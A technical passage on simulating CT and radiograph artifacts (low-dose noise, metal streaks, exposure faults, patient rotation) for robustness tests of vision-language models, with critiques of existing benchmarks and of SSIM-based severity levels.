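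### Real low-dose scans

Real pairs of full-dose and low-dose patient scans are hard to find because, as Liu, Corino and colleagues argue, exposing patients to repeated CT scans is unethical. The best-known paired collection, *Low-Dose CT Image and Projection Data*, has full-dose and quarter-dose scans for 299 patients, but the quarter-dose scans are simulated with the method of Yu and colleagues. Testers can still use them because the method adds noise to the raw data and has been validated at similar doses.

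| Collection | Subjects | Source of the low dose | Same subject at both doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Dose CT Image and Projection Data* | 299 patients (head, chest and abdomen) | Validated simulation on raw data, 25% of the dose | Yes |
| LIDC-IDRI | 315 low-dose and 695 standard-dose patients (chest) | Real scans, tube current of 80 mA or less | No |
| Piglet scans | An animal | Real scans at 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the tube current | Yes |
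| 2DeteCT | Laboratory samples, 5,000 slices | Real scans at a thirtieth of the tube current | Yes |

The low-dose scans in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung scans with nodules marked by radiologists, are the most useful for checking whether a simulation predicts model errors on real patients. The low-dose and standard-dose scans come from different patients, so testers have to compare groups with similar nodules, and small differences between the groups will be hard to interpret. Testers can use the piglet scans from *Sharpness-aware Low dose CT denoising using conditional generative adversarial network* and the 2DeteCT samples to check whether simulated noise looks realistic, but not to answer questions about human disease.

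Kiss and colleagues used 2DeteCT to compare simulated noise with real noise. They simulated photon noise and cross-talk, a leak of signal between neighbouring detector pixels, and trained neural networks to remove noise. Networks trained on real noise produced better reconstructions from real noisy scans than networks trained on simulated noise, so the simulation differed from real noise in ways that affected the networks. It is unclear how much this difference would affect a VLM, because removing noise depends on its fine statistics much more than answering a question does.

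Another option is to train a network to produce low-dose images. Liu, Corino and colleagues trained CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one style to another without matched pairs, on standard-dose and low-dose scans from LIDC-IDRI. A nodule classifier trained on ordinary standard-dose images detected 57% of the malignant nodules in real low-dose scans, compared with 74% when it was trained on CycleGAN's images. Using such images in a paired test is riskier than using them for training, because a generative network can remove or invent a small nodule, which would change the right answer without the tester noticing.

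### How metal causes streaks

Metal streaks come mainly from beam hardening and photon starvation, and scatter adds to them.

Reconstruction assumes that twice as much material gives twice the line integral p, but beam hardening breaks this assumption. Suppose half the photons have an energy of 60 keV and half 100 keV. The attenuation of titanium is about 3.5 per centimetre at 60 keV and 1.2 at 100 keV. Behind a rod 1 cm thick, the fraction of photons remaining is (e^−3.5 + e^−1.2)/2, or 0.166, so p is 1.80. Behind two such rods, p is 3.08 instead of 3.60, because the first rod has already hardened the beam. The rays that cross both rods therefore show too little attenuation, and the reconstruction puts a dark band between the rods.

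Photon starvation is an extreme form of the noise problem in the low-dose calculation. For 80 keV photons, 3 cm of steel has a line integral of about 14. Out of 100,000 photons, an average of 0.08 would get through, so most readings would be zero. A larger share of higher-energy photons gets through, but the readings are still extremely noisy and leave fine bright and dark streaks.

Scatter lowers p most where few photons arrive directly. Adding 50 scattered photons to the 674 that came straight through the tissue lowers p only from 5.00 to 4.93, but adding 50 to the 15 that arrive behind metal lowers it from 8.8 to 7.3. Scatter therefore causes dark bands in much the same places as beam hardening does.

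### Inserting an implant

To simulate these effects, testers start with an image in HU and place a metal object where a patient could have one, such as screws in a vertebra, a hip replacement or a dental filling. The object should not cover the finding that the question asks about. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Divide the slice into water-like tissue, bone and metal. A simple rule is to treat values below about 200 HU as water of varying density and higher values as bone.
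2. Project each material separately to get its path length L along every ray.
3. Add up the photons over the energies E in the beam: N = Σ N₀(E) · exp(−Σ μ(E) · L) + S. The inner sum runs over the three materials, and S is the scatter.
4. Add photon and electronic noise, apply the floor, and take the logarithm.
5. Apply the correction for beam hardening in water that scanners normally use.
6. Reconstruct the slice, convert it to HU and apply the window.

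The path lengths do not depend on energy, so three projections are enough for any number of energies. For the correction in step 5, the tester computes p for a range of water thicknesses and uses the resulting curve to convert each reading into the value a single-energy beam would have given. Without the correction, cupping appears even where there is no metal, so the tester can also simulate cupping by omitting the correction.

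A constant scatter term S is crude, because real scatter depends on the patient's shape. XCIST, an open-source CT simulator, can model the X-ray energies, scatter, electronic noise and cross-talk in more detail. Kiss and colleagues estimate that simulating the full physics for a large enough training set would take several years of computing, so they left out scatter and used a single energy. A single energy is acceptable for low-dose noise but not for metal streaks, because it removes beam hardening. Simulating a few hundred slices for a VLM test takes far less computing than simulating a training set.

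Testers could also use existing data from a challenge on metal artifact reduction run by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Its organisers used XCIST to combine clinical images with virtual metal objects. *MedQ-Bench* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether VLMs can judge image quality, cites these data. As with MR-ART for MRI motion, testers would have to write the medical questions themselves.

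Even without streaks, an implant can affect a model's response or change the correct answer to a question, such as whether the image shows a foreign object. Testers can separate these effects from those of the streaks by preparing three versions of each slice: the original, one with the metal shape but no streaks, and one with both. Any drop in performance between the second and third versions is due to the streaks.

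Hospital scanners often have software that reduces metal artifacts by replacing the readings most corrupted by the metal with estimates. This correction weakens the streaks but can blur tissue near the implant. The procedure above imitates an uncorrected image, so it represents a bad case more than a typical one.

### What drawn streaks get wrong

A quick way to simulate metal streaks is to draw bright and dark lines radiating from a white spot on the reconstructed image, but these lines have no connection to the anatomy. In a real slice, the dark bands follow the rays with the most attenuation, so they join two implants, or an implant and a thick bone. The same implant therefore produces a different pattern in the shoulder than in the wrist, which drawn lines don't reproduce.

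Opaque lines also cover the tissue beneath them, whereas a real streak mostly brightens or darkens the tissue, so the edge of an organ often remains visible. A test with opaque lines may therefore hide findings that a radiologist could still see through real streaks. A model may also recognise or ignore the artificial pattern for reasons that don't apply to real scans.

Among the main test suites, only MedFM-Robust includes metal streaks; none of MedQ-Deg's 18 degradations involves metal. Cui and colleagues say they model "metal-induced streaks and beam-hardening cupping", but the paper does not describe either operation. Readers interpreting the results for these artifacts should check in the released code whether the streaks are simulated from a sinogram or drawn as lines on the image.

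### Sparse-view and limited-angle CT

To simulate sparse-view CT, the tester keeps only evenly spaced angles of the sinogram, such as every tenth one, and reconstructs the slice from them. To simulate limited-angle CT, the tester removes a continuous range of angles before reconstructing the slice.

With few views, the lines that back-projection draws through a small dense object separate into streaks. The streaks begin at a distance of roughly the object's width divided by the angle between views in radians. For a calcification 2 mm wide and 60 views over half a turn, that distance is about 4 cm. With 800 views, it is about half a metre, which is outside the body. If a range of angles is missing, edges parallel to the missing rays blur, while other edges stay sharp. For example, if the scan lacks horizontal rays, the front and back surfaces of an organ blur.

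Xu and colleagues describe both sparse-view and low-dose noise as "extremely common in practice". This is true of low-dose scanning, but doubtful for sparse views. The number of views is part of the scan's design, and hospitals normally reduce the dose by lowering the tube current, as in all the low-dose data in the table above. Users may also have little choice in the number of views. In *A comprehensive study on the relationship between image quality and imaging dose* (2011), the cone-beam scanner had a fixed minimum spacing between views, so evenly spaced sets of between 182 and 364 views were impossible and the study also had to use simulation. Some special equipment, such as breast tomosynthesis, does use limited-angle scans, but an ordinary CT scan of the chest or abdomen does not.

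Liu and colleagues count 1,440 sparse-view, 1,440 limited-angle and 1,116 low-dose samples in MedQ-Deg. The first two types, which routine scanners seldom produce, make up about 72% of its CT-specific samples. A large average drop in performance on CT artifacts could come mostly from these, so a hospital should look at the low-dose result separately.

### When the picture has lost its CT values

Most of the question-answering sets behind these benchmarks store each CT slice as an 8-bit image with a window already applied. A typical soft-tissue window has a width of 400 HU and a centre of 40 HU, so it runs from −160 to 240 HU. Lung, bowel gas and the air around the patient all appear equally black, and the denser parts of bone and any metal all appear equally white.

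Simulating low-dose noise from the clipped image puts too much noise in the chest and too little behind bone. For a ray through 20 cm of lung at −850 HU, the correct contribution to p is 0.6, but clipping the lung at −160 HU raises it to 3.4. The simulated photon count is then 16 times too low, and the noise is four times too high. For 4 cm of bone at 1,000 HU, clipping lowers the contribution from 1.6 to 1.0, so the simulated photon count is 1.8 times too high.

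Clipping affects simulated metal streaks even more, because streaks depend on dense material and clipped bone hardens the beam too little. If a dark streak then lowers values by 150 HU, bone clipped at 240 HU drops to 90 HU and turns grey. In the original scan, the same bone might fall from 1,000 to 850 HU and would still be white in this window. The simulated image could therefore suggest a bone lesion that the real artifact would not produce.

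Some testers may scale the grey levels to run from 0 to 1 and treat them as attenuation. The photon count then depends on an arbitrary scale, and a label such as "quarter dose" has no physical meaning. MedQ-Deg (Liu et al.) describes its low-dose fault as Poisson noise applied to the sinogram, but gives neither a photon count nor a conversion from grey levels to attenuation. Its severity levels can still be valid as levels of visible damage, since radiologists set them, but they should not be read as doses.

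The tester can recover part of the information. If the window is known, a grey level g corresponds to −160 + 400 · g/255 HU in the example, to within about 1 HU. If the window is unknown, the tester can estimate it from two familiar tissues. Fat is usually near −100 HU and muscle near 50 HU. If fat has grey level 38 and muscle 134, one grey level spans 150/96, or about 1.6 HU, and the window is about 400 HU wide. The tester can then set the air around the patient to −1,000 HU and give white bone a plausible value such as 700 HU. The tester also has to guess the pixel size, for instance from the usual width of the body part.

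These repairs are good enough for moderate low-dose noise in a liver or brain slice, where most of the tissue lies inside the window. They are also acceptable for sparse-view and limited-angle artifacts, whose simulation contains no exponential and so doesn't depend on the absolute scale. The tester should still restore the air to about −1,000 HU, because the soft-tissue window reduces the step from muscle to air from about 1,050 HU to 210 HU, which would make the streaks from the body's outline five times too weak.

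Testers need the original DICOM files, the format in which scanners save images, to simulate metal streaks and cupping, to make any claim about a particular dose, and to ask about bone, calcification or lung when the display window has clipped them. These files contain the pixel size and the numbers needed to convert stored values to HU. Their values are often capped at 3,071 HU, so they don't show the true attenuation of metal that was already in the patient. This doesn't matter for a simulated implant, because the tester takes the attenuation of titanium or steel from published tables.

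The CT pictures in many question-answering sets come from public collections where the original scans are still available. Matching each picture to its slice takes some work, but the tester can then keep the question and answer, simulate the artifact on the original values, and apply the same window to both versions.

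## Simulating badly exposed, rotated and blurred radiographs

A plain radiograph needs no reconstruction, so testers can simulate most exposure faults directly on the image. They first have to convert its grey levels back into photon counts. Darker pixels received more photons, and the grey level roughly follows the logarithm of the count. The examples below assume 4,500 photons per pixel at black and 150 at white, a ratio of 30 to 1. The count at grey level g (0 for black, 255 for white) is then N(g) = 4,500 · 30^(−g/255). This conversion is only approximate because hospital software also sharpens edges and adjusts contrast.

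### Underexposure

Underexposed film looked pale. Digital systems adjust brightness automatically. *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing* explains that exposure therefore no longer affects how black the image looks, but still affects the noise. An underexposed digital radiograph has normal brightness but too much noise.

*Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* (Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita, 2026) describes the two standard measures of exposure. The exposure index (EI) is 100 times the dose at the detector in micrograys, for a standard beam. The deviation index (DI) compares the EI with the target EI for the examination, and is calculated as DI = 10 · log₁₀(EI/target EI). The target dose for the GE machines in the study was about 2.5 micrograys, an EI of 250.

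At that dose, about 1,500 photons reach each 0.14 mm-wide pixel, so the relative noise (1/√N, as in CT) is 2.6%. Cutting the exposure to a quarter leaves 375 photons, which doubles the relative noise to 5.2% and gives a DI of −6. Behind the heart and spine, where perhaps 150 photons arrive at full exposure, the same cut raises the noise from 8% to 16%.

To simulate this, a tester adds only the missing noise, as in CT. For a fraction a of the original exposure, the change in grey level is

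Δg = 75 · x · √[(1 − a)/(a · N(g))]

where x is a random number from a standard normal distribution and 75 is 255/ln 30, which converts a relative change in the count into grey levels. At a quarter of the exposure, the added grain has a standard deviation of about 11 grey levels in the whitest areas and 2 in the blackest. Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere would put too much grain on the lungs and too little on the heart.

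If a dataset has shrunk a radiograph from 2,500 pixels across to 500, its noise should be about five times weaker, because each pixel averages 25 original ones. Some hospital software also removes noise, so a real underexposed image may look cleaner than the simulation. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial neural network that reduces noise two- to fourfold.

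Darkening a stored image is a poor way to simulate underexposure. Halving every grey level also halves the existing noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Darkening also changes the brightness in the wrong direction, since an underexposed film is pale. Brightness changes can simulate a different fault, in which the software applies the wrong grey-level setting, and testers should label them as that fault.

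### Overexposure and saturation

Four times the target exposure gives a DI of +6 and half the relative noise. The patient receives an unnecessary dose, but the picture is slightly better. Tsalafoutas and colleagues note that digital detectors can receive far more radiation than film could and still give images that look fine.

The image degrades only when the detector saturates and gives the same reading for every count above its maximum. This happens first where the most photons arrive, in the lungs and the air around the patient. In the example, a detector that saturated at 1,500 photons would merge all grey levels below 82 into one. The fine markings of the lung would disappear, and so could the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

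To simulate saturation, testers should clip the dark end of the picture and then restore the overall brightness. Brightening an 8-bit picture until it clips removes detail from the bright end instead, erasing it in the bones and heart.

### Scatter and grid lines

Scattered photons add a haze that reduces contrast. If 100 direct photons arrive beside a rib and 90 behind it, the difference is 10%. Adding 100 scattered photons to each count raises them to 200 and 190, and the difference falls to 5%.

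As in CT, scatter matters most where few direct photons arrive. In the example, 150 scattered photons double the count behind the spine but raise it by only 3% in the darkest parts of the lung. A tester can reproduce this by converting the picture to photon counts, blurring a copy over several centimetres, adding a fraction of the copy to the original and converting back. Lowering the contrast of the finished picture does not reproduce it, because that weakens all areas equally.

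Many machines blur the lines of the anti-scatter grid by moving it during the exposure, or remove the lines in software, but a stationary grid can leave visible lines. A tester can simulate these by multiplying the photon counts by 1 + m · cos(2πfx), where f is the number of lines per millimetre, x is the position across the grid and m is the strength, typically a few percent.

The grid stripes in the image a VLM receives depend heavily on how the software shrinks the picture. Suppose a grid has 4 lines per millimetre and the pixels are 0.14 mm wide. If the software keeps every fifth pixel without smoothing, the samples are 0.7 mm apart, which is too coarse to capture the real pattern, and a false pattern appears with a stripe every 3.5 mm. If the software smooths the picture properly first, the stripes almost vanish. Testers should therefore add grid lines at full resolution and shrink the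 picture with the model's own software.

A grid pattern also has to suit the patient. According to Tsalafoutas and colleagues, radiographers don't use grids for children or for thin body parts such as hands. In the chest X-ray dataset that Cheng and colleagues used, the normal and pneumonia images come from children aged one to five, so grid lines would be unrealistic on at least half of their test images.

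Cui and colleagues don't describe how they simulate either the X-ray faults or the CT metal streaks in MedFM-Robust. A reader has to check the code to learn whether "exposure variation" adds grain or only changes brightness.

### Movement during the exposure

Each detector pixel adds up the photons that arrive during the exposure, so movement blurs edges along the direction of motion and doesn't produce the repeated ghost images seen in MRI.

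The length of the smear is speed multiplied by exposure time. In Tsalafoutas and colleagues' measurements with an aluminium block at the chest stand, a GE machine needed an exposure of about 70 milliseconds at 70 kV and 12 milliseconds at its highest voltage. A body part moving at 5 cm per second would smear by 3.5 mm in the longer exposure and 0.6 mm in the shorter. With 0.14 mm pixels, the smears would be 25 and 4 pixels long, and shrinking the image fivefold would reduce the shorter one to less than a pixel. Patients, especially large ones, can need longer exposures than the block.

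To simulate movement, the tester averages copies of the radiograph shifted along a short path, preferably after converting pixel values to photon counts. Blurring the whole image simulates a patient who sways. Breathing blurs the diaphragm more than the spine, so to simulate it the tester needs a mask for the moving parts.

Xu and colleagues describe movement in X-rays as "streaking artifacts and reduced contrast resolution". Loss of contrast in small details fits this mechanism, but streaks across the picture don't.

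### Turning the picture and turning the patient

"Rotation" can mean that the image is tilted or that the patient has turned about the body's long axis. Rotating the image simulates only the first. It doesn't change distances or brightness within the body, and a reader can undo it by rotating the image back.

When the patient turns, structures at different depths shift sideways by different amounts. A point z centimetres in front of the rotation axis moves sideways by z · sin θ when the patient turns by θ. If the inner ends of the collarbones lie 10 cm in front of the back of the spine, a 10° turn shifts them by 1.7 cm relative to it. Radiographers look for this shift, and the guidelines that Dasegowda and colleagues summarise require the spine to be centred between the collarbones.

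Rotating the patient can also change how large the heart looks. Doctors often call the heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest. If rotation widens the outline of a 14 cm heart by 1.5 cm and the chest stays 30 cm wide, the ratio of heart width to chest width rises from 0.47 to 0.52. The beam also passes through more muscle on one side than the other, which makes one lung paler, and the paler lung can look diseased.

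Editing a single radiograph can't properly reproduce the effects of rotating a patient, because the image doesn't record depth. With a chest CT, a tester can rotate the volume, add up the attenuation along the rays from a virtual X-ray tube and convert the sums to a radiograph. The clean image in the paired test should come from the same volume without the rotation, because radiographs computed from CT are less sharp than real ones.

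Scaling a picture has a similar limitation. Radiographers usually take bedside radiographs from the front with the tube close to the patient, which magnifies the heart more than the chest wall. Enlarging a stored picture magnifies both equally, so the ratio of heart width to chest width doesn't change.

### When geometry changes the right answer

By convention, the patient's left side appears on the right of a radiograph. Rotating or cropping the image can change the correct answer to a question about it, and a test that keeps the original answer will mark correct responses as errors.

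| Change | Question | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by 5° | Is there fluid at the base of a lung? | None, if both bases stay in the frame |
| Turn by 180° | Is the opacity in the upper left of the picture? | An opacity there moves to the lower right |
| Turn by 180° | Which of the patient's lungs has the opacity? | None, but the model must notice the turn |
| Mirror image | Which of the patient's lungs has the opacity? | The sides appear swapped |
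| Crop the top | Is there air outside the lung at its tip? | The picture may no longer contain the evidence |
| Crop one side | Is the heart enlarged? | Nobody can measure the width of the chest |

Even a small rotation can cut off a finding, because the corners of the image leave the frame. If the outer corner of a lung base lies 50 pixels from the bottom and side edges of a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image, a 10° rotation in one direction moves it about 21 pixels outside the frame. A small collection of fluid often shows only in that corner of the lung. Padding the image before rotating it avoids the problem.

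When a crop removes the only sign of disease, "no abnormality visible" is a reasonable answer for the cropped image, even though the patient is ill. Testers should remove such pairs or use them to check whether the model detects missing anatomy.

The opposite mistake is to treat a readable image as unreadable. Cheng and colleagues define strong artifacts as those that make an image "ungradable", and they include strong rotation among them. But a person can turn a rotated image back, so a model that gives the correct diagnosis arguably does better than one that reports poor image quality instead.

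### MRI transforms on chest X-rays

Cheng and colleagues used TorchIO for three of their five faults (bias field, motion and noise), including on 200 chest X-rays. But TorchIO describes the result of *RandomBiasField* as an "MRI bias field artifact" and its motion transform as an MRI artifact too, and X-ray machines produce neither of these artifacts.

On a radiograph, the bias-field transform produces smooth false shading and adds no grain. Real radiographs can have smooth shading too, for example when a misaligned grid blocks more of the beam on one side. Halving the exposure on one side adds about 52 grey levels to everything there if the software doesn't compensate, so a lung at 60 becomes 112 and the heart at 160 becomes 212. A bias field with a factor of 1.5 instead multiplies these values to 90 and 240, which also raises the contrast between the lung and the heart.

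The motion transform's effect depends on how the testers loaded the picture. As with flat MRI slices, version 1 of TorchIO turns and shifts an ordinary 2D picture without adding ghosts. If the tester asks for a single movement, the code returns about half of these pictures unchanged. Shifts are also unreliable, because TorchIO treats each pixel of a plain array as 1 mm wide. A "10 mm" shift is 10 pixels, which is 4% of the width of a 224-pixel picture but only 0.4% of a 2,500-pixel one.

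If the testers instead arranged the array so that its third axis ran across the image, the transform would add ringing and displaced copies of the ribs, which no X-ray detector produces. The results of Cheng and colleagues are weak evidence for this second arrangement, at least for MRI. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged poor quality in 82.5% of brain scans with strong motion but in none with strong rotation, which would be odd if the motion transform had only rotated the images.

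Such a test can still show whether a model is sensitive to unfamiliar shading or doubled edges, and whether it mistakes them for disease. Cheng and colleagues suggest that artifacts that make the lungs look more opaque push models towards answering "diseased", because opacity is also a sign of lung disease. But the size of the drop in this test doesn't predict how the model will do on radiographs of patients who moved. Noise is the closest of the three transforms to a real X-ray fault.

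### How common these faults are

Studies of rejected radiographs give the best counts of serious faults. *Digital radiography reject analysis* (Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe, 2023) covers 76,325 images from two New Zealand departments, which rejected 7.86% and 5.91% of their images.

| Reason for rejection | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning error | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Patient moved | 5.8% | 10.5% |
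| Wrong exposure | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Poor inspiration | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Image artifacts, including grid lines | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Across the two departments, staff rejected about 5.6% of all images for positioning, 0.5% for movement and 0.3% for exposure. Bantas and colleagues did not record whether the badly exposed images were overexposed or underexposed. They cite earlier work suggesting that underexposure is more likely, since software can usually correct an overexposed image.

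Rejection rates vary widely between hospitals. *ACPSEM position paper*, a set of recommendations for X-ray quality control in Australasia, gives 8 ± 2% as an appropriate rate for digital systems and 5 ± 2% for children. *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography* (Ofori‐Manteaw and Amevorwoshie, 2025) reports a rate of 16.5%, and 34.9% for skulls and sinuses, in a Ghanaian hospital that used computed radiography, an older digital technique with removable plates. In *Enhancing patient safety through radiograph rejection analysis*, the rate was 17% during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff were reluctant to touch patients to position them, and later fell to 11%. Exposure can also account for a much larger share of rejections than in New Zealand, as in a Nigerian study cited by Dasegowda and colleagues, where it accounted for 60%.

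A VLM in a hospital would mostly receive images that staff had accepted, but many of these also have faults. Dasegowda and colleagues put most rejection rates for chest X-rays at 4–15%, yet they cite one study in which only 17% of 800 chest X-rays met all the quality criteria, and another in which only 4% of children's chest X-rays did. Many of these faults are minor, such as a slight turn or a beam wider than necessary. Others are unavoidable, for example when a patient is too ill to take a deep breath.

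A test meant to represent hospital images should therefore give more weight to turned patients, cut-off anatomy and shallow breaths than to movement or grid lines. The main test suites include cropping and rotated images, but none simulates a turned patient or a shallow breath. Real examples of the worst faults are hard to get because, as Dasegowda and colleagues point out, hospitals don't usually archive rejected radiographs.

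AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, analysed 38,916 examinations at one hospital and found a mean deviation index (DI) of −3.1, about half the target exposure. Much of that offset may come from badly chosen targets. After they shifted the mean DI of each group of similar examinations to zero, 23.1% of examinations still lay beyond ±3, meaning less than half or more than twice the group's typical exposure. The standard deviation after this adjustment was about 2.8, so a DI of −6, a quarter of the typical exposure, is uncommon but realistic.

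Many machines store these same values in the image file, so hospitals can use them to find real underexposed images for a test. Hospitals should compare only images from the same machine and type of examination. When Tsalafoutas and colleagues X-rayed the chest of one dummy with different preset programs on a single machine, the DI ranged from 1.9 to 4.1.

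## Setting the severity and checking that images stay readable

A paired test needs artifacts strong enough to challenge the model but mild enough that a human reader can still answer the question. The main test suites set artifact strength in three ways. A fourth, using physical units, is easier to relate to hospital practice.

### How the suites set their levels

Cheng and colleagues preset two strengths for each type of artifact. Weak artifacts leave an image "partially obscured yet still interpretable", while strong ones make it ungradable, meaning nobody could reliably call it normal or diseased. Models have to diagnose the weakly degraded images and report that the strongly degraded ones are unusable. These definitions are sensible, but the paper doesn't describe doctors checking that the simulated images met them. Cheng and colleagues list the preset strengths as a limitation and recommend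 setting a threshold on a measured quantity, such as the difference between the degraded image and the original.

In MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues set severity using SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Their five levels are SSIM bands: 0.90–0.98, 0.80–0.89, 0.70–0.79, 0.60–0.69 and 0.50–0.59. For each fault, a binary search tries a setting, checks the SSIM and halves the remaining range until it reaches the band. Some faults never reach the lowest band, so the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. Cui and colleagues don't say whether the level 5 average leaves these faults out or includes them at a weaker strength. The software also stores the settings it finds. If it reuses them on other images, some of those images may fall into a different band.

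For MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues had three board-certified radiologists view a continuous range of strengths for each kind of fault and mark two thresholds. Diagnostic features remain intact at L1, while diagnosis is difficult but still feasible at L2. This is the only one of the three methods that depends on what a doctor can see. But each threshold covers a whole fault type, even though a blur that is harmless for a large liver mass can hide a hairline fracture.

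The paper also doesn't report how well the radiologists agreed or how their thresholds were combined. If they had set the L2 limit for noise at standard deviations of 12, 20 and 30 grey levels, the average of about 21 would be well above the limit set by one of them. Such disagreement is common. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) cites a study of artificially degraded images in which radiologists agreed 70.4% of the time when they ranked images, but 25% of the time when they scored them on a fixed scale. Testers who use radiologists should therefore ask them to compare images rather than score them where possible, and publish how much their answers vary.

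MedQ-Deg's levels rank severity but don't measure the size of the steps between them. L1 is "mild" in the paper but "moderate" on its project page, *MedQ-Deg Benchmark*. Liu and colleagues describe a "cliff effect" because accuracy falls faster from L1 to L2 than from L0 (the clean image) to L1. Part of this effect may come from a larger increase in severity between L1 and L2.

### Physical units

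Testers can also define a severity level as a quarter of the dose, a 5 mm head movement halfway through the scan, or a deviation index of −6. Other testers can reproduce such a level, and a hospital can compare it with its own records. None of the three suites defines its levels this way. Cheng and colleagues' TorchIO settings come closest, but a nominal millimetre is only a pixel in an ordinary picture file.

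The same physical value degrades some scans more than others, because the effect also depends on the patient's size and when a movement happens. A test should keep this variation, since it also occurs in hospital scans. Physical units also don't give a common scale for comparing noise with motion.

Readability needs a separate check, and it depends on the purpose of the scan. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* describes a study of MRI scans accelerated by undersampling. Readers rated 65 of 69 volumes good enough for possible screening at accelerations of up to 14 times, but the limit for a full diagnosis was lower. A VLM test could follow the same design by choosing physical values that hospitals encounter and then asking readers what they can still use the images for.

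### Why equal SSIM is not equal damage

For two patches x and y, *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) gives the formula

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches. The constants are c₁ = (0.01·L)² and c₂ = (0.03·L)², where L is the range of possible values, 255 for an 8-bit picture. The same paper says that people usually regard a score above 0.9 as excellent and one below 0.8 as a sign of possible visible loss of structure.

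In an example brain MRI slice of 256 × 256 pixels, normal tissue has a brightness of 80 and a small lesion has a brightness of 104. A bias field halves the brightness at the left edge of the brain, doubles it at the right edge and changes smoothly in between. A patch multiplied by b has an SSIM of about [2b/(1 + b²)]² if the constants are negligible. This is 0.64 at both edges and 1 in the middle, with an average of 0.87 over the tissue. In very smooth tissue, where the constant c₂ dominates, the average is closer to 0.93. A reader would still see the lesion, because it remains 30% brighter than its surroundings wherever it lies (52 against 40 at the left edge, or 208 against 160 at the right edge).

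Suppose the slice is clean except for a square of 20 × 20 pixels around the lesion, which is filled with noise strong enough to hide it. With the common 11-pixel patches, the square affects about 900 of the 65,536 patches. Even if SSIM falls to zero in all of them, the image still scores 0.986. By this measure, the corruption is milder than the mildest level in MedFM-Robust, although it hides the only evidence of disease.

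Black background can distort the score even more. Suppose that air fills 60% of the slice and the tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels everywhere. If brightness within a typical tissue patch varies by about 20 grey levels, the tissue scores 0.93. The air has no structure to preserve, so with the same noise it scores only 0.28. The whole slice scores 0.54, which would put it in the most severe band, even though the lesion stands out from its surroundings by three times the noise.

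The choice of L can change the level too. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* that a large L pushes SSIM towards 1. They also report that scikit-image, a common Python library, set L to 2 by default for images with decimal values, which is correct if the values run from −1 to 1. If the slice runs from 0 to 1, L should be 1, and using the default raises the noisy slice's score from 0.54 to 0.77.

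| Change to the slice | SSIM | MedFM-Robust level | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias field, tissue only | 0.87 | 2 | Visible |
| Bias field, with 60% air | 0.95 | 1 | Visible |
| Noise over the lesion only | 0.99 | Milder than 1 | Hidden |
| Noise everywhere, tissue only | 0.93 | 1 | Visible |
| Noise everywhere, with 60% air | 0.54 | 5 | Visible |
| The same noisy slice, with L twice too large | 0.77 | 3 | Visible |

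Small shifts also lower SSIM even though they barely affect image quality, and the score may miss local changes that are medically crucial, according to *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on eye photographs. Cui and colleagues include rotation, scaling and translation among their faults, so a small shift that no radiologist would mind could count as fairly severe.

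Evidence that SSIM reflects image quality as radiologists judge it is mixed. Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation*, used real brain scans of healthy people who lay still and then moved on purpose. SSIM correlated strongly with the ratings of radiologists and radiographers, but the correlation dropped markedly when the calculation included the background, which covered more than 60% of the image. It also depended on how the brightness was normalised. In the *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020), radiologists' rankings matched the SSIM rankings for the best entries but not for the order of second and third place. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which SSIM stayed fairly stable while removing more and more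 k-space data visibly degraded brain scans.

SSIM is thus reasonable for ranking strengths of one fault on one kind of scan, provided that the testers mask the background and report L, but it doesn't reliably make two faults equally severe. If ghosting causes a larger drop in performance than noise at the same MedFM-Robust level, that may be because SSIM is less sensitive to ghosting, so the search had to make the ghosts stronger to reach the target SSIM band.

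### Readable for which question?

Whether an image is readable depends on the question. A chest X-ray with saturated lungs may still show whether the heart is enlarged, but not whether there is a thin line of air beside the lung. A very noisy brain scan can show a large tumour but not its type. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) uses a scale for radiologists that partly captures this. "Diagnostic" images support a definite diagnosis, "screening-only" images show major lesions but not their details, and "non-diagnostic" images require a new scan. It is therefore fair to use a screening-only image to ask whether there is a mass, but not to ask for a tumour's grade.

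Dohmen and colleagues argue that changes to an image are acceptable if they don't affect the task. For example, healthy tissue can look slightly different if the task is to find a tumour. An image with obvious faults can therefore still be readable for a particular question.

Liu and colleagues reviewed the image–question pairs and discarded about 8.3% of them, but the paper gives two accounts of this review. The main text says the radiologists discarded a pair if the fault had wiped out the features needed to answer the question, or if the wording alone revealed the answer. The appendix lists other grounds: a poor original, the wrong modality, an L2 image with no diagnostic content left, an L2 image that looked the same as the original, or a fault that doesn't occur in that modality. It also mentions a lack of visual connection between question and image. Only the main text describes checking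 that the evidence needed to answer the question survived. For example, an L2 image that clearly shows a healthy liver could pass the appendix's test even if the question is about a small lesion that has disappeared.

Discarding L2 images that looked unchanged may make the measured drop at L2 somewhat too large for the chosen strength. It removes images on which the fault happens to be harmless. Those images would count in a hospital, and the model would probably get them right.

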